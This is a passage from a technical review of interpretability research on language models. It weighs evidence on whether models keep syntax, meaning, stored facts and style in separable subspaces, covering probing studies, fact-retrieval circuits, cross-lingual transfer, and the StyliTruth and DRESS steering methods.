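The removed direction differs from sentence to sentence, so these results do not identify a single subspace for syntax or for meaning. There are 96 syntactic centroids, one for each template, and a separate semantic centroid for every sentence. Removing syntax from a new sentence this way requires knowing its template and collecting other sentences that use it, while removing meaning requires translations of the sentence.

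One could test a fixed subspace for syntax by removing from every sentence all the dimensions that the 96 centroids span, which number at most 96. LEACE would do something similar and guarantee that no linear classifier could recover the template. Removing a fixed subspace would work less well for meaning, because the about 2,000 semantic centroids together probably span most of what distinguishes the sentences.

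### One map for every sentence

Saha and colleagues look for fixed subspaces, using one matrix for all sentences to produce a syntactic block and a semantic block. They test all three grades of separation: a reordering of the neurons, a rotation and a general invertible map. They train on matched pairs, as was done for the earlier sentence encoders, but keep the language model frozen.

The training set contains 3,900 pairs of paraphrases from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a sentence with the same structure but different words. One contrastive loss pulls a sentence and its structural match together in the syntactic block, and another pulls the paraphrases together in the semantic block. No loss term directly penalises leakage between the two blocks.

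The test used 627 new sentences from a brain-imaging study, with the retrieval scores described in "What it means to separate syntax, meaning, facts and style". The syntax score compares how well the two blocks find structural matches, and the meaning score compares how well they find paraphrases. These are the scores when only the nearest neighbour counts:

| Model | Score | Reordering | Rotation | Invertible map |
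|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Syntax | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| | Meaning | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | Syntax | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| | Meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Syntax | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| | Meaning | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The paper's main text attributes the scores in one table to GPT-2 XL, but they are for Pythia 410M, as the table's caption and the full table in the appendix show.

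No model had a clear division between syntax neurons and meaning neurons, and GPT-2 XL showed no sign of one. Rotation alone produced most of the separation. Allowing the map to stretch and shear as well raised the meaning score considerably in two of the models, which suggests that their syntactic and semantic subspaces are not orthogonal. It did not raise the meaning score in Pythia 410M.

The scores are easy to misread because they are ratios. A meaning score of 0.66 means that the syntactic block found the right paraphrase about a third as often as the semantic block did, so a substantial amount of meaning leaked into the syntactic block. The scores also don't show how often either block succeeded. A syntax score of 0.94 could come from success rates of 80% and 5%, or from 16% and 1%.

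Shared words may account for part of the separation. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this for meaning, since paraphrases often repeat words. They find the syntactic result more striking because structural matches rarely share a token at the same position. But their examples of structural matches include "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting". All ten examples in the set contain "through", "their" and "when". If the tokenizer splits an earlier word into one extra piece, every later word shifts by one position and a position-by-position count misses the repetition. The representation is an average over all tokens, so a block could find many of the matches by encoding these function words. The templates in the DeepSeek-V3 experiments fix only the word classes, which makes this shortcut less useful there.

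A flexible map could also create a separation that isn't in the model's representations, and the paper's appendix describes several controls for this. Besides testing recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues checked their method on Swin-Base, a vision model, by separating the content of pictures from their artistic style. With an invertible map, the style block's neighbours matched a picture's style about 16 times as often as the content block's neighbours did. When the researchers shuffled the training labels, this ratio fell to about 1. They also tried to separate a picture's exact content from the digit it showed, which should be impossible because the content determines the digit. The method scored −0.08 for the digit, compared with 0.57 for style.

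These controls show that the method does not produce a separation when the labels are arbitrary, but none of them used a language model. The shuffled version would be simple to repeat on one by pairing sentences at random during training and checking that both scores fall to zero. Some of the maps for the vision model also had condition numbers of about 10,000, which means they can magnify very faint differences. The rotation scores are therefore the safer evidence about how language models organise their representations.

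With invertible maps, the scores were similar across GPT-2 XL's layers, whereas Acevedo and colleagues found that meaning was strongest in the middle of the network. The two findings are compatible because Acevedo and colleagues' neighbourhood measure reflects how prominent meaning is in the representation, while a learned map can pick out a weak signal.

Saha and colleagues also used the blocks to predict the brain activity of people reading the test sentences. The semantic block predicted activity in the language areas better than the syntactic block did, but the undivided representation predicted it best.

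Neither study tested whether the separated parts have separate effects on a language model's behaviour. Saha and colleagues showed this for recurrent networks and propose testing it in pretrained models next. A test would ablate one block and then run the remaining layers. If the syntactic block is specific to grammar, removing it should lower accuracy on pairs like those in BLiMP but leave the model able to tell a paraphrase from an unrelated sentence. Most of the reported scores come from the second-to-last layer, but the ablation should be done earlier because the model does little computation after that layer.

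### Whether syntax probes detect syntax

Much of the earlier evidence for syntax in language models comes from probes. The best known is the structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019. It learns a matrix B such that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

is close to the number of steps between words i and j in the sentence's parse tree. In "The dog bit the man", both nouns attach to "bit", so "dog" and "man" are two steps apart. To recover the tree, the researcher links all the words in the way that makes the total distance smallest, and counts how many links are correct.

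A probe trained on ordinary sentences could use meaning to guess these links. Dogs often bite, so "dog" and "bit" are likely to be linked wherever they appear together. To test for this, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on ordinary English and tested them on "Jabberwocky" sentences, whose content words they had replaced with invented ones. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. If the probes detected only syntax, they should have done equally well on both kinds of sentence.

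All the probes did worse on the invented words. A variant of the structural probe, trained to get the links themselves right, lost an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but with BERT it still beat a baseline without context by 20.4 points. The structural probe itself lost more of its advantage. With that probe, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignored the words altogether fell by 53%, and GPT-2 did slightly worse than a rule that linked each word to the next.

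Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that probe scores on ordinary text do not isolate syntax, but they make no claim about how much syntax the models represent. Some of the drop in scores on text with invented words may come from missing grammatical information rather than missing meaning. A model can learn from its training text that "put" needs both an object and a place, but it has had no chance to learn which constructions an invented verb takes.

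Real words in nonsensical combinations avoid this problem. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* builds nonsense sentences in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian by replacing words only with others that occur elsewhere in the same syntactic context. Its probe had to find the word that each word depends on and name the relation between them. On English, the probe's score fell from 67.9% to 63.8% with a multilingual version of BERT, and from 52.2% to 45.7% with mGPT, a multilingual model that reads from left to right. The largest drop was on Arabic with mGPT, from 53.4% to 39.9%.

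Across the five languages and both models, the probe kept between 75% and 96% of its original score. It did worse when the replacement words matched only in word class, so some of the drop in looser tests probably comes from ungrammatical sentences rather than lost meaning. The probes rely partly on meaning, but most of what they recover does not depend on it.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found that the distance between words is a larger problem for structural probes than meaning. In tests on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT, how predictable a word was in its context had almost no effect on accuracy. But putting three words between the subject and verb of a simple sentence, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell for words deep inside nested clauses,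 and at a depth of ten the probe did no better than distances in the untransformed representation. The probes tend to link words that are close together, which is often right in English but is not a grammatical rule.

Results also vary between kinds of grammar. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review covering 147 studies that use probes, reports higher accuracy for word classes and agreement (such as singular subjects with singular verbs) than for argument structure, which concerns the participants a verb requires. Argument structure is one of the areas where grammar depends most on what the words mean.

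### Whether probe scores predict grammatical behaviour

A probe could recover a parse tree that the model never uses. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether probe accuracy was related to model behaviour in 32 models of up to eight billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on each model, then measured how accurately the probes parsed the grammatical sentences in BLiMP and how accurate the model itself was on the BLiMP pairs. If models rely on the structure that probes recover, those with better probe scores should also be more accurate on the pairs.

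They found almost no such relationship. Differences in the structural probe's accuracy explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). The accuracy of a probe that identified which word each word depends on explained none of it. Across BLiMP's 13 categories, the only significant relationship was for anaphor agreement, such as choosing between "himself" and "herself", and it appeared with two of the three probes.

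Even that exception may be a coincidence. As a control, Agarwal and colleagues trained a probe to recover how similar words are according to a simple model of word meaning that ignores context. The probe's accuracy should have little to do with grammar, but it significantly predicted how well the models handled irregular word forms.

The researchers also compared probes and behaviour sentence by sentence. For four difficult sets of pairs, they identified a link in the parse tree that should matter for the choice, such as the link between a subject and its verb. In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe found the link but the model chose wrongly, or the reverse, in 40% to 60% of cases. Unrelated errors would produce a similar figure. For example, if the probe and the model were each right 70% of the time, they would disagree in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases.

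This is strong evidence against using a probe's score to rank models by grammatical ability, but weaker evidence that the models do not use the syntax in their representations. A comparison across 32 models can miss a moderate relationship, especially when most of the models do well on BLiMP. Many BLiMP pairs also depend on the properties of particular words, which an unlabelled tree does not record. Above all, Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the models' internals. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of probing in general and intervenes on the models' components instead. The LEACE experiments on word classes suggest that models use some linearly encoded syntactic information.

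Newer probes test for grammaticality instead of a parse tree. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from books and newspapers and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of six models to tell the damaged sentences from the originals. The classifier then did better than the models' own probabilities on three English grammar tests, although the errors in those tests are much subtler than shuffled words.

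When both sentences in a pair were grammatical but only one was plausible, the order reversed, and the classifier did substantially worse than probability. This is relevant to Winston and Kolter's finding that ordinary models favour a sensible but ungrammatical sentence over an absurd but grammatical one. Probability combines grammar with plausibility, but a linear readout of the hidden states can partly separate them.

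The English classifier also worked in other languages without further training. With Gemma 2 9B, it scored a grammatical Swedish sentence above an ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probability. In Japanese, the figures were 70% and 59%. Probability was still slightly more accurate on closely matched pairs in Dutch.

An even simpler method gives a similar result. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used a single direction in each of 25 models:

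θ = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the mean representation of grammatical sentences and μ₀ the mean for ungrammatical ones. After centring the data, they classified a sentence x as grammatical if θ·x was positive. This method is much less likely to fit accidental patterns than a classifier with thousands of adjustable weights. As a check, they applied it to the token just before an error appears, where nothing should yet distinguish the two sentences, and found no meaningful difference from probes trained on shuffled labels.

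The direction θ also separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for kinds of error not used to compute it and, to some degree, in other languages. Li and Kim also tested it on data sets about plausibility, truth and how easy a scene is to imagine, and report that such properties cannot fully explain the separation. Unlike the DeepSeek-V3 centroids, θ stays the same for every sentence, but it captures only whether a sentence is well formed. "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog" are both grammatical, so there is no reason to expect θ to distinguish their structures.

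Neither of these studies shows that a model uses the grammaticality signal to choose its words. Removing the signal could test this, but may be difficult. Wang and colleagues found that a classifier restricted to about ten well-chosen neurons still worked well, and that even randomly chosen neurons carried some of the signal, so removing any one direction might leave copies of it elsewhere.

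## Whether ordinary models store facts apart from wording

A good paraphrase keeps a sentence's facts as well as its meaning, so the experiments on syntax and meaning do not isolate facts. To study facts, researchers ask a model for the same fact in different forms and compare both the answers and the parts of the network that produce them. A database stores the capital of France once, and every query about it reads the same entry. If a language model worked like this, it would store each fact in one place regardless of how the question was worded, and it would make sense to look for a single subspace that holds facts.

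### One fact, six kinds of question

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested this idea with 230 simple facts, such as countries' capitals and the instruments musicians play. It asked for each fact in six ways: completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, picking the right answer from four, picking the wrong answer from two, and judging a statement true or false.

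They followed the facts through 105 checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) of OLMo-3-7B. A fact emerges on a task at the first checkpoint where the model gives the right answer an average probability above 0.6, after adjusting for chance. The task itself emerges when at least a quarter of the facts pass this test. If all the tasks drew on one store, a fact available through one task should be available through every other task the model can already do:

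E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, t̄), E(t))

Here E(f, t) is when fact f emerges on task t, E(f, t̄) is when it first emerges on any other task, and E(t) is when task t emerges. For example, multiple choice emerged at step 99,000, so if the model could complete "The capital city of France is" by step 80,000, it should have been able to pick Paris from a list by step 99,000.

Facts missed this deadline in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases tested, and in 50.3% of cases for a 32-billion-parameter model. But a single store of facts could also produce such failures. For example, if each fact had one strength, and multiple choice required a strength of 0.3 while completion required 0.7, a fact with a strength of 0.5 would pass multiple choice and fail completion. The results partly fit this explanation, because facts that had emerged on a multiple-choice task were often missing from tasks in which the model had to produce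 the answer.

At least 6% of facts failed to carry over from completion to open questions, and at least 16% failed to carry over the other way. Difficulty does not fully explain this, because if completion were simply harder, every fact available through completion would also be available through open questions.

Elhelo and colleagues also found that the log-probability of a right answer is not the sum of one term for the fact and one for the task. The interaction between fact and task explained 23% of the variance in the final model. This is weaker evidence against a single store. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so facts differ less in log-probability when the task is easy, which creates an interaction even if all the tasks use the same stored entry.

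The researchers then looked for the parameters behind each answer in four other models. For one fact and one task, they trained a mask that selects attention heads and neurons. Its loss has four parts:

- **Necessity.** Switching off the selected parts should reduce the probability of the right answer to chance.
- **Sufficiency.** The researchers replace "France" with meaningless letters and restore the selected parts' activity from the original prompt. The right answer should then return.
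- **Specificity.** Neither intervention should affect other facts on the same task, or the same fact on other tasks.
- **Sparsity.** The mask should select as few parts as possible.

The researchers tested the masks on wordings not used in training. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the selected parts lowered accuracy on the target fact and task by 29% to 89%, and on everything else by at most 8%. Restoring the selected parts' activity recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost by hiding the country's name. The researchers did not allow the masks for one fact to overlap, but the masks were almost entirely separate even without this rule.

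The model therefore relies on some different parts for the same fact when the form of the question changes, though the forms may also share parts. The specificity loss penalises any mask that includes a shared part, so if a model retrieved a fact from one place and then processed it differently for each task, the masks would include only the later steps. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that other parameters may also help to encode the fact.

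Step-by-step reasoning seems to combine several of these task-specific parts. When Gemma-2-9B answered questions about which countries landmarks are in, switching off a task's own parts lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% for direct answers but only 12% to 30% with reasoning. Switching off another task's parts lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers but by 11% to 31% with reasoning. Removing a fact by targeting one kind of question could therefore leave the model able to recall it through reasoning.

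### Recognising the subject and retrieving the fact

Different forms of a question may share the step that recognises its subject. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons that respond to one person or place. They gave each model several prompts about the same subject and ranked its neurons by

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

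where z is a neuron's activation relative to its usual level. The score is high for a neuron that responds strongly and consistently to the subject, whatever the prompt is about.

For 99% of 200 well-known subjects, the top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced a normalised score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, but left the score for Donald Trump at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. The researchers then replaced subjects' names with "X", started from an average representation of all the subjects, and activated one neuron. The right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63.3% of 109 questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another subject's neuron.

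The same neuron usually ranked first for misspellings of Obama's name, and the method was similarly robust to acronyms and to names for Paris in several languages. This is good evidence that this model represents at least famous subjects independently of wording, though the effects were weaker in other model families. The neuron identifies Obama but does not by itself specify a fact about him, since the same neuron gives access to different facts.

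*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) studies the next step, in which the model processes a subject's name until it can give the requested fact. For example, the model should complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

To find where this processing can stop, they first copy the representation of Merkel's name at one layer into all later layers, so that the name receives no further processing. They look for the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German". They then search for the layers needed to reach that point, starting from the name's initial embedding and jumping ahead as far as possible each time. In the skipped layers, they replace the name's representations with those from a matching prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers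 "German", it did not need Merkel's information in those layers. In the example, the search jumps to layer 4 and then to layer 8.

To look for an alternative path, the researchers repeat the search without requiring it to end where the first one did. They tested 2,000 prompts on each of two models:

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average steps in the main path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
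| Average layer where the main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average steps in the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

There is strong evidence that retrieval is distributed across layers, since it usually takes several of them. Most paths in Qwen are non-contiguous, but only a third of those in Llama are. A layer may be necessary because it puts the representation into a usable form rather than because it stores part of the fact.

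The alternative paths show that the network can compute the same answer in more than one way. For about a third of the prompts, Hochman and colleagues could join the start of one path to the end of another. But they found the alternative paths by intervening on the models, and they do not know whether the models use them in ordinary operation. Their greedy search can also miss paths, so a fact may have more of them than they found.

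The representation at the end of a path does not always contain everything the model needs. When the researchers kept only that representation and gave the earlier layers Gates's information, Llama failed on 44.5% of the prompts. The model can use the subject's representation from several layers when it processes later words, so removing a subspace at one layer may come too late to remove the fact.

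### Facts and grammar at different model sizes

*Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) compares how language ability and stored facts change with model size, using 23 models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. The language score combines BLiMP with tests of word senses, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. The score for stored facts comes from questions the models had to answer without a reference text.

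Each doubling of model size was associated with a rise of about 0.041 in the fact score and 0.020 in the language score, on scales from 0 to 1. Size explained 81% of the variance in the fact scores but only about half in the language scores. Collado-Montañez and colleagues see this as support for small models that look facts up, like those in "Language models trained to learn grammar without facts". But the models came from seven families with different training data, and some families did better on language while others did better on facts.

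*Neurograf v1* (2026) avoids this difficulty because the five Romanian models it describes were trained on the same 131 billion tokens in the same order. The grammar test has 100 pairs of continuations, one correct and one incorrect, and its margin is the correct continuation's average log-probability per token minus the incorrect one's. The fact test has 1,000 questions from the Romanian version of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, on which guessing would score 25%.

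| Parameters | Grammar margin | Quiz accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 1.47 | 35.9 |
| 560 million | 1.61 | 42.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.71 | 51.6 |
| 3.2 billion | 1.77 | 61.4 |
| 6 billion | 1.78 | 65.0 |

The grammar margin barely changed beyond 1.5 billion parameters, while quiz accuracy kept rising. The models were all trained on the same text, so the difference must come from what they could learn from it. The developers suggest that the simple contrasts in their grammar test require less capacity than the facts do.

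This pattern can arise without separate storage. Suppose a language has 1,000 common grammatical patterns and the training text also contains a million rare facts. A model with room for 11,000 items learns all the grammatical patterns, because they help with almost every sentence, and 1% of the facts. A model with room for 101,000 items learns the same grammatical patterns and 10% of the facts. The grammar score stays the same and the fact score rises tenfold. This happens whether the model keeps the two kinds of item in separate directions or mixes them completely, because the scores measure only how much it has learned.

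### Whether a fact carries over to another language

Translation changes nearly all of a sentence's wording and keeps its facts, so it is a demanding test of whether the two are separate. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, inserted 2,048 invented facts into the training text of bilingual models. One was that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, always in varied wording. The researchers then fitted

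accuracy in A = α + β_A · (mentions in A) + β_B · (mentions in B)

and measured transfer as β_B/β_A, the value of a mention in the other language relative to a mention in the same one. The real learning curve flattens as mentions increase, so this ratio is only an approximation.

Between English and Arabic, a model with 360 million parameters had a transfer score of 0.9%, averaged over both directions. A thousand mentions in one language therefore had about the same effect on what the model learned in the other as nine mentions in that other language. A model with seven billion parameters scored 5.9%.

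To find out why so little transferred between English and Arabic, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers. A word that was token 500 in one copy was token 66,036 in the other. Transfer was −2.6%, which is zero within the error of the estimate, so different tokens were enough to prevent it. When matching tokens shared half the numbers in their embeddings, transfer rose to 82.7%. Replacing each Arabic word with an English equivalent, while keeping Arabic word order and grammar, raised transfer between the real languages from 0.9% to 12.6%. With a shuffled dictionary, transfer was only 3.0%, so the shared tokens also had to share meanings.

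These models had to learn that two unfamiliar names referred to the same company, so they might have transferred facts poorly because they failed to match the names, not because they stored the facts separately. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using two artificial languages that shared names for people, cities and years but no other words. Its small models answered more than 99% of questions correctly in the language where they had learned the fact, but between 40% and 100% in the other.

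Blum and colleagues compared representations of the same fact in the two languages, X and Y, with the average of

sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

where sim is the average cosine similarity between two groups of representations. A value of 1 means that examples are as similar across languages as they are within one language. Across many training runs, this score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. Runs in which more facts appeared in both languages tended to score higher on both measures, so the correlation alone does not prove that shared representations cause transfer.

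The training data influenced whether the representations merged. When some cities and years appeared mainly in one language, the language helped to predict the answer, and adding facts that increased this imbalance made transfer worse than adding facts that removed it. One model transferred all its facts about years but not all its facts about cities, so whether a fact is stored once or separately for each language can depend on the kind of fact.

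In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested whether real facts a model had learned in English transferred to Persian. They continued training an English model on Persian text after deleting every sentence that named the subject of any of 500 facts. The model then chose each fact's answer from five similar candidates in Persian. It chose correctly for 39.9% of the facts it had answered correctly in English and 24.4% of the others. Before the Persian training, these figures were 27.5% and 24.1%, so the wider gap is evidence that some knowledge transferred. When trained on the full Persian text instead, the model scored 59.7% on the facts it had answered correctly in English.

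Deleting a similar amount of unrelated Persian text did not lower accuracy, which rules out the smaller training set as the cause. Adding the subjects' Persian names back in neutral sentences made the scores worse, which suggests that the model did not fail because it had never seen those names. Transfer also depended on how often a subject appeared in the English text. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, it was close to the level expected without Persian training. For those with between 100,000 and 10 million, it was 46% to 51%. This may help explain why Yona and colleagues found such stable neurons for famous subjects.

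### Answering from a grammatical template

The wording of a question can also determine which fact a model retrieves. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies models that associate a subject area with a word-class template. For example, if geography questions in the training text usually have the form of "Where is Paris located?", a model could learn to answer questions of that form with a country. It could use the word "Paris" to choose France, without using the meaning of "located". It would then also answer "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?"

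The researchers trained OLMo-2 models further on facts from Wikipedia, with one template for each kind of fact. They then changed the words or used a template that belonged to another kind of fact. These are the accuracies for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

| Wording of the prompt | Usual template | Another fact type's template |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
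| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words of the same classes | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The model was at least as accurate when words were replaced with antonyms as when they were replaced with synonyms. With the original wording, changing the template lowered accuracy by more than half. The model had clearly learned to rely on the form of the prompt, but the template was not enough by itself, since accuracy was only 0.13 when it was filled with random words. Shaib and colleagues report that a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but such answers were uncommon in this experiment.

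The training data also encouraged the shortcut. The researchers used vague statements, such as that one thing has "a fundamental association with" another, to avoid giving away the subject area. The model could not tell from this wording whether the answer should be a country or a capital, so the template was one of the few clues available. The experiment shows that a model can learn to choose facts by grammatical form, but it does not measure how often this happens with ordinary training text, where the words usually make the question clear.

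Their test of existing models is harder to interpret. The researchers counted a template as familiar for an example if the model had answered that example correctly with the template's original wording. On classifying the sentiment of tweets with synonyms in the templates, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 in familiar templates and 0.48 in the others, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a close synonym, so this method would produce some drop even without any link between syntax and subject area.

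### What a fact subspace would have to contain

None of these studies looked for a subspace of the hidden states that holds facts. Elhelo and colleagues selected neurons and attention heads, and Hochman and colleagues selected layers. A shared subspace could still exist, because different parameters could write the same fact into the same directions. A truth direction would not qualify, because it indicates whether a claim is true without specifying the fact ("Steering style and truth separately while a model writes").

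To test this convincingly, researchers would find a candidate subspace using one form of question, then remove it while the model answered other forms. If the subspace held the facts themselves, accuracy should fall equally for open questions, multiple choice and other languages, but the model's grammar should remain intact and it should still understand the question. The researchers would have to remove the subspace at several layers, because information can take alternative paths through the model, and also test answers with step-by-step reasoning.

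The evidence makes it unlikely that a single subspace of this kind covers all facts. Models trained on two languages can represent the same fact separately in each, and the form of a question affects which parts of the network are necessary to answer it. A subspace that covered every form and language might also have to be so large that removing it would damage much else. Subspaces for particular subjects, or for one kind of fact asked in one way, are more plausible. The neurons for famous people and places suggest that a model can identify a subject in much the same way across different wordings, even if it then retrieves the fact in different ways.

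## Steering style and truth separately while a model writes

Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *StyliTruth*, first released in 2025, that steering a model toward Shakespearean English made its answers less truthful, which suggests that the model does not keep style separate from facts. They call this effect stylization-induced truthfulness collapse and attribute it to parts of the network where the directions for style and truth overlap. Their method, also called StyliTruth, makes these directions perpendicular and then steers along both.

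StyliTruth extends DRESS, a method for steering style alone, which Ma, Xu and colleagues introduced in *DRESSing Up LLM* (2025). They tested DRESS on 400 questions in each of two styles and measured style, fluency and meaning, but not truthfulness. They measured meaning by how similar the text embeddings of the steered and unsteered answers were. This similarity can stay high when a fact changes, as it did for Adeola's near-copies, so the tests could easily have missed false answers.

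### From matched answers to steering vectors

Both methods act on attention heads, the components of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. Each head outputs a vector a, and the methods add a steering vector to it before the layer combines the heads' outputs. In Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, the main model in both studies, a has 128 numbers.

The style directions come from matched answers, since an ordinary model has no labelled tone vectors like those in Steerling-8B. One data set has about 4,000 questions, each with an answer in Shakespeare's style and an ordinary version of the same answer. The other has matched Chinese answers for the style of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an 18th-century novel. For truth, Shen and colleagues used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They paired true and false answers to the same question, which gave 2,312 pairs, and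 had GPT-4o translate them into Chinese.

They then trained two linear probes on each head, one to distinguish stylised answers from ordinary ones and one to distinguish true answers from false ones. For each distinction, they kept the heads whose probes did best on held-out answers. Some heads were selected for both style and truth, and the method differs most from DRESS in how it treats these shared heads.

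To find a head's style directions, they subtract its output for each ordinary answer from its output for the stylised one. These differences form the rows of a matrix ΔA_s, which singular value decomposition splits into

ΔA_s = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The vectors vᵢ are perpendicular directions in the head's output space. The differences have the largest total squared length along v₁, the next largest along v₂, and so on, and σᵢ is the square root of the total along vᵢ. The first K directions span the style subspace. Applying the same procedure to the true and false answers gives a truth subspace.

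In a shared head, the researchers first remove the style subspace from the truth differences. If the columns of V_s are the K style directions, they compute

P = I − V_s V_sᵀ and ΔÃ_t = ΔA_t P

and then decompose ΔÃ_t to get new truth directions ṽᵢ. This step, orthogonal deflation, is the subtraction from the two-dimensional example, applied to K style directions at once. While the model writes, a shared head's output becomes

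ã = a + Σᵢ λ_{s,i} v_{s,i} + Σᵢ λ_{t,i} ṽ_{t,i}

Heads on only one list receive only that list's sum. The strength λ changes from token to token:

λᵢ = γ · (σᵢ/d) · (ā⁺ − a)·vᵢ

Here ā⁺ is the head's average output for the stylised (or truthful) answers, d is 128, and γ sets the strength of the style or truth steering. Suppose the average stylised answer has a reading of 3 along a direction, the current token has a reading of 1, and γσᵢ/d is 0.5. The method adds 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1, which moves the token halfway to the average. It leaves a reading of 3 unchanged and lowers a reading of 4. DRESS instead multiplies a fixed push by a factor between 0 and 2, so it can weaken the push but never reverse it.

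### How much truthfulness the model lost

GPT-4o judged whether each answer was correct and whether it was helpful, with instructions to ignore style. A separate classifier judged whether it was in the intended style. The table also includes ITI, an older method that chooses heads with probes but adds a single vector to each.

| Method | Shakespeare: in the style (%) | Shakespeare: truthful and informative (%) | Chinese novel: in the style (%) | Chinese novel: truthful and informative (%) |
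|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 68.1 |
| ITI | 98.8 | 19.4 | 97.5 | 9.7 |
| DRESS | 97.5 | 33.3 | 98.8 | 30.6 |
| StyliTruth without deflation | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 31.9 |
| StyliTruth | 97.5 | 38.9 | 91.3 | 50.0 |

Shen and colleagues do not include an unsteered model in their main comparison. The 68.1% comes from the K = 0 row of their test of different subspace sizes. With no directions to add, the model is effectively unsteered, and its style score is almost zero, as expected. They report no such row for Shakespeare, so readers can't tell from their results how much truthfulness the model lost in English.

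The paper does not give the size of the test sets either, but nearly all the truth scores are multiples of 1/72 and the style scores are multiples of 1/80. In the Chinese test, the unsteered model therefore gave 49 good answers out of 72, and the model without deflation gave 23. StyliTruth gave 36, so deflation recovered half of the loss.

With 72 answers per method, the standard error of a difference is about 8 percentage points. The 18-point gain from deflation in Chinese is a little over two standard errors. StyliTruth's lead over DRESS in the Shakespeare test is only four answers, which could easily be chance. The pattern across models is more convincing. Shen and colleagues also tested Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, and StyliTruth beat DRESS on this measure in all eight combinations of model and style, by 1 to 19 points. These results are not independent, since they appear to use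 the same questions.

Shen and colleagues take both the truth directions and the test questions from TruthfulQA, and do not say whether the questions overlap. Any overlap would favour StyliTruth over methods that steer only style, but would matter less in the comparison with the version without deflation, which also steers towards truth. Two other papers use separate questions for finding and testing a direction. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) divides 81 TruthfulQA questions between the two steps. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses 200 questions to find a direction for correctness and the other 617 to test it, and a test set of that size would reduce the standard error to about 3 points. It also includes a control that StyliTruth lacks, in which steering Qwen2-7B along a random direction changed accuracy by only 0.8 points, which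 was not significant.

### False answers and failed answers

Much of the collapse is a failure to answer the question. In the Chinese test, GPT-4o rated 56 of StyliTruth's 72 answers as informative, compared with 29 for DRESS. The gap was smaller for truthfulness alone, with 37 answers rated truthful for StyliTruth and 25 for DRESS. Asked in Chinese whether Apple computers can get viruses, the model steered with ITI replied only with a phrase meaning roughly "why bother about that?" The reply fits the novel's style but makes no false claim about computers.

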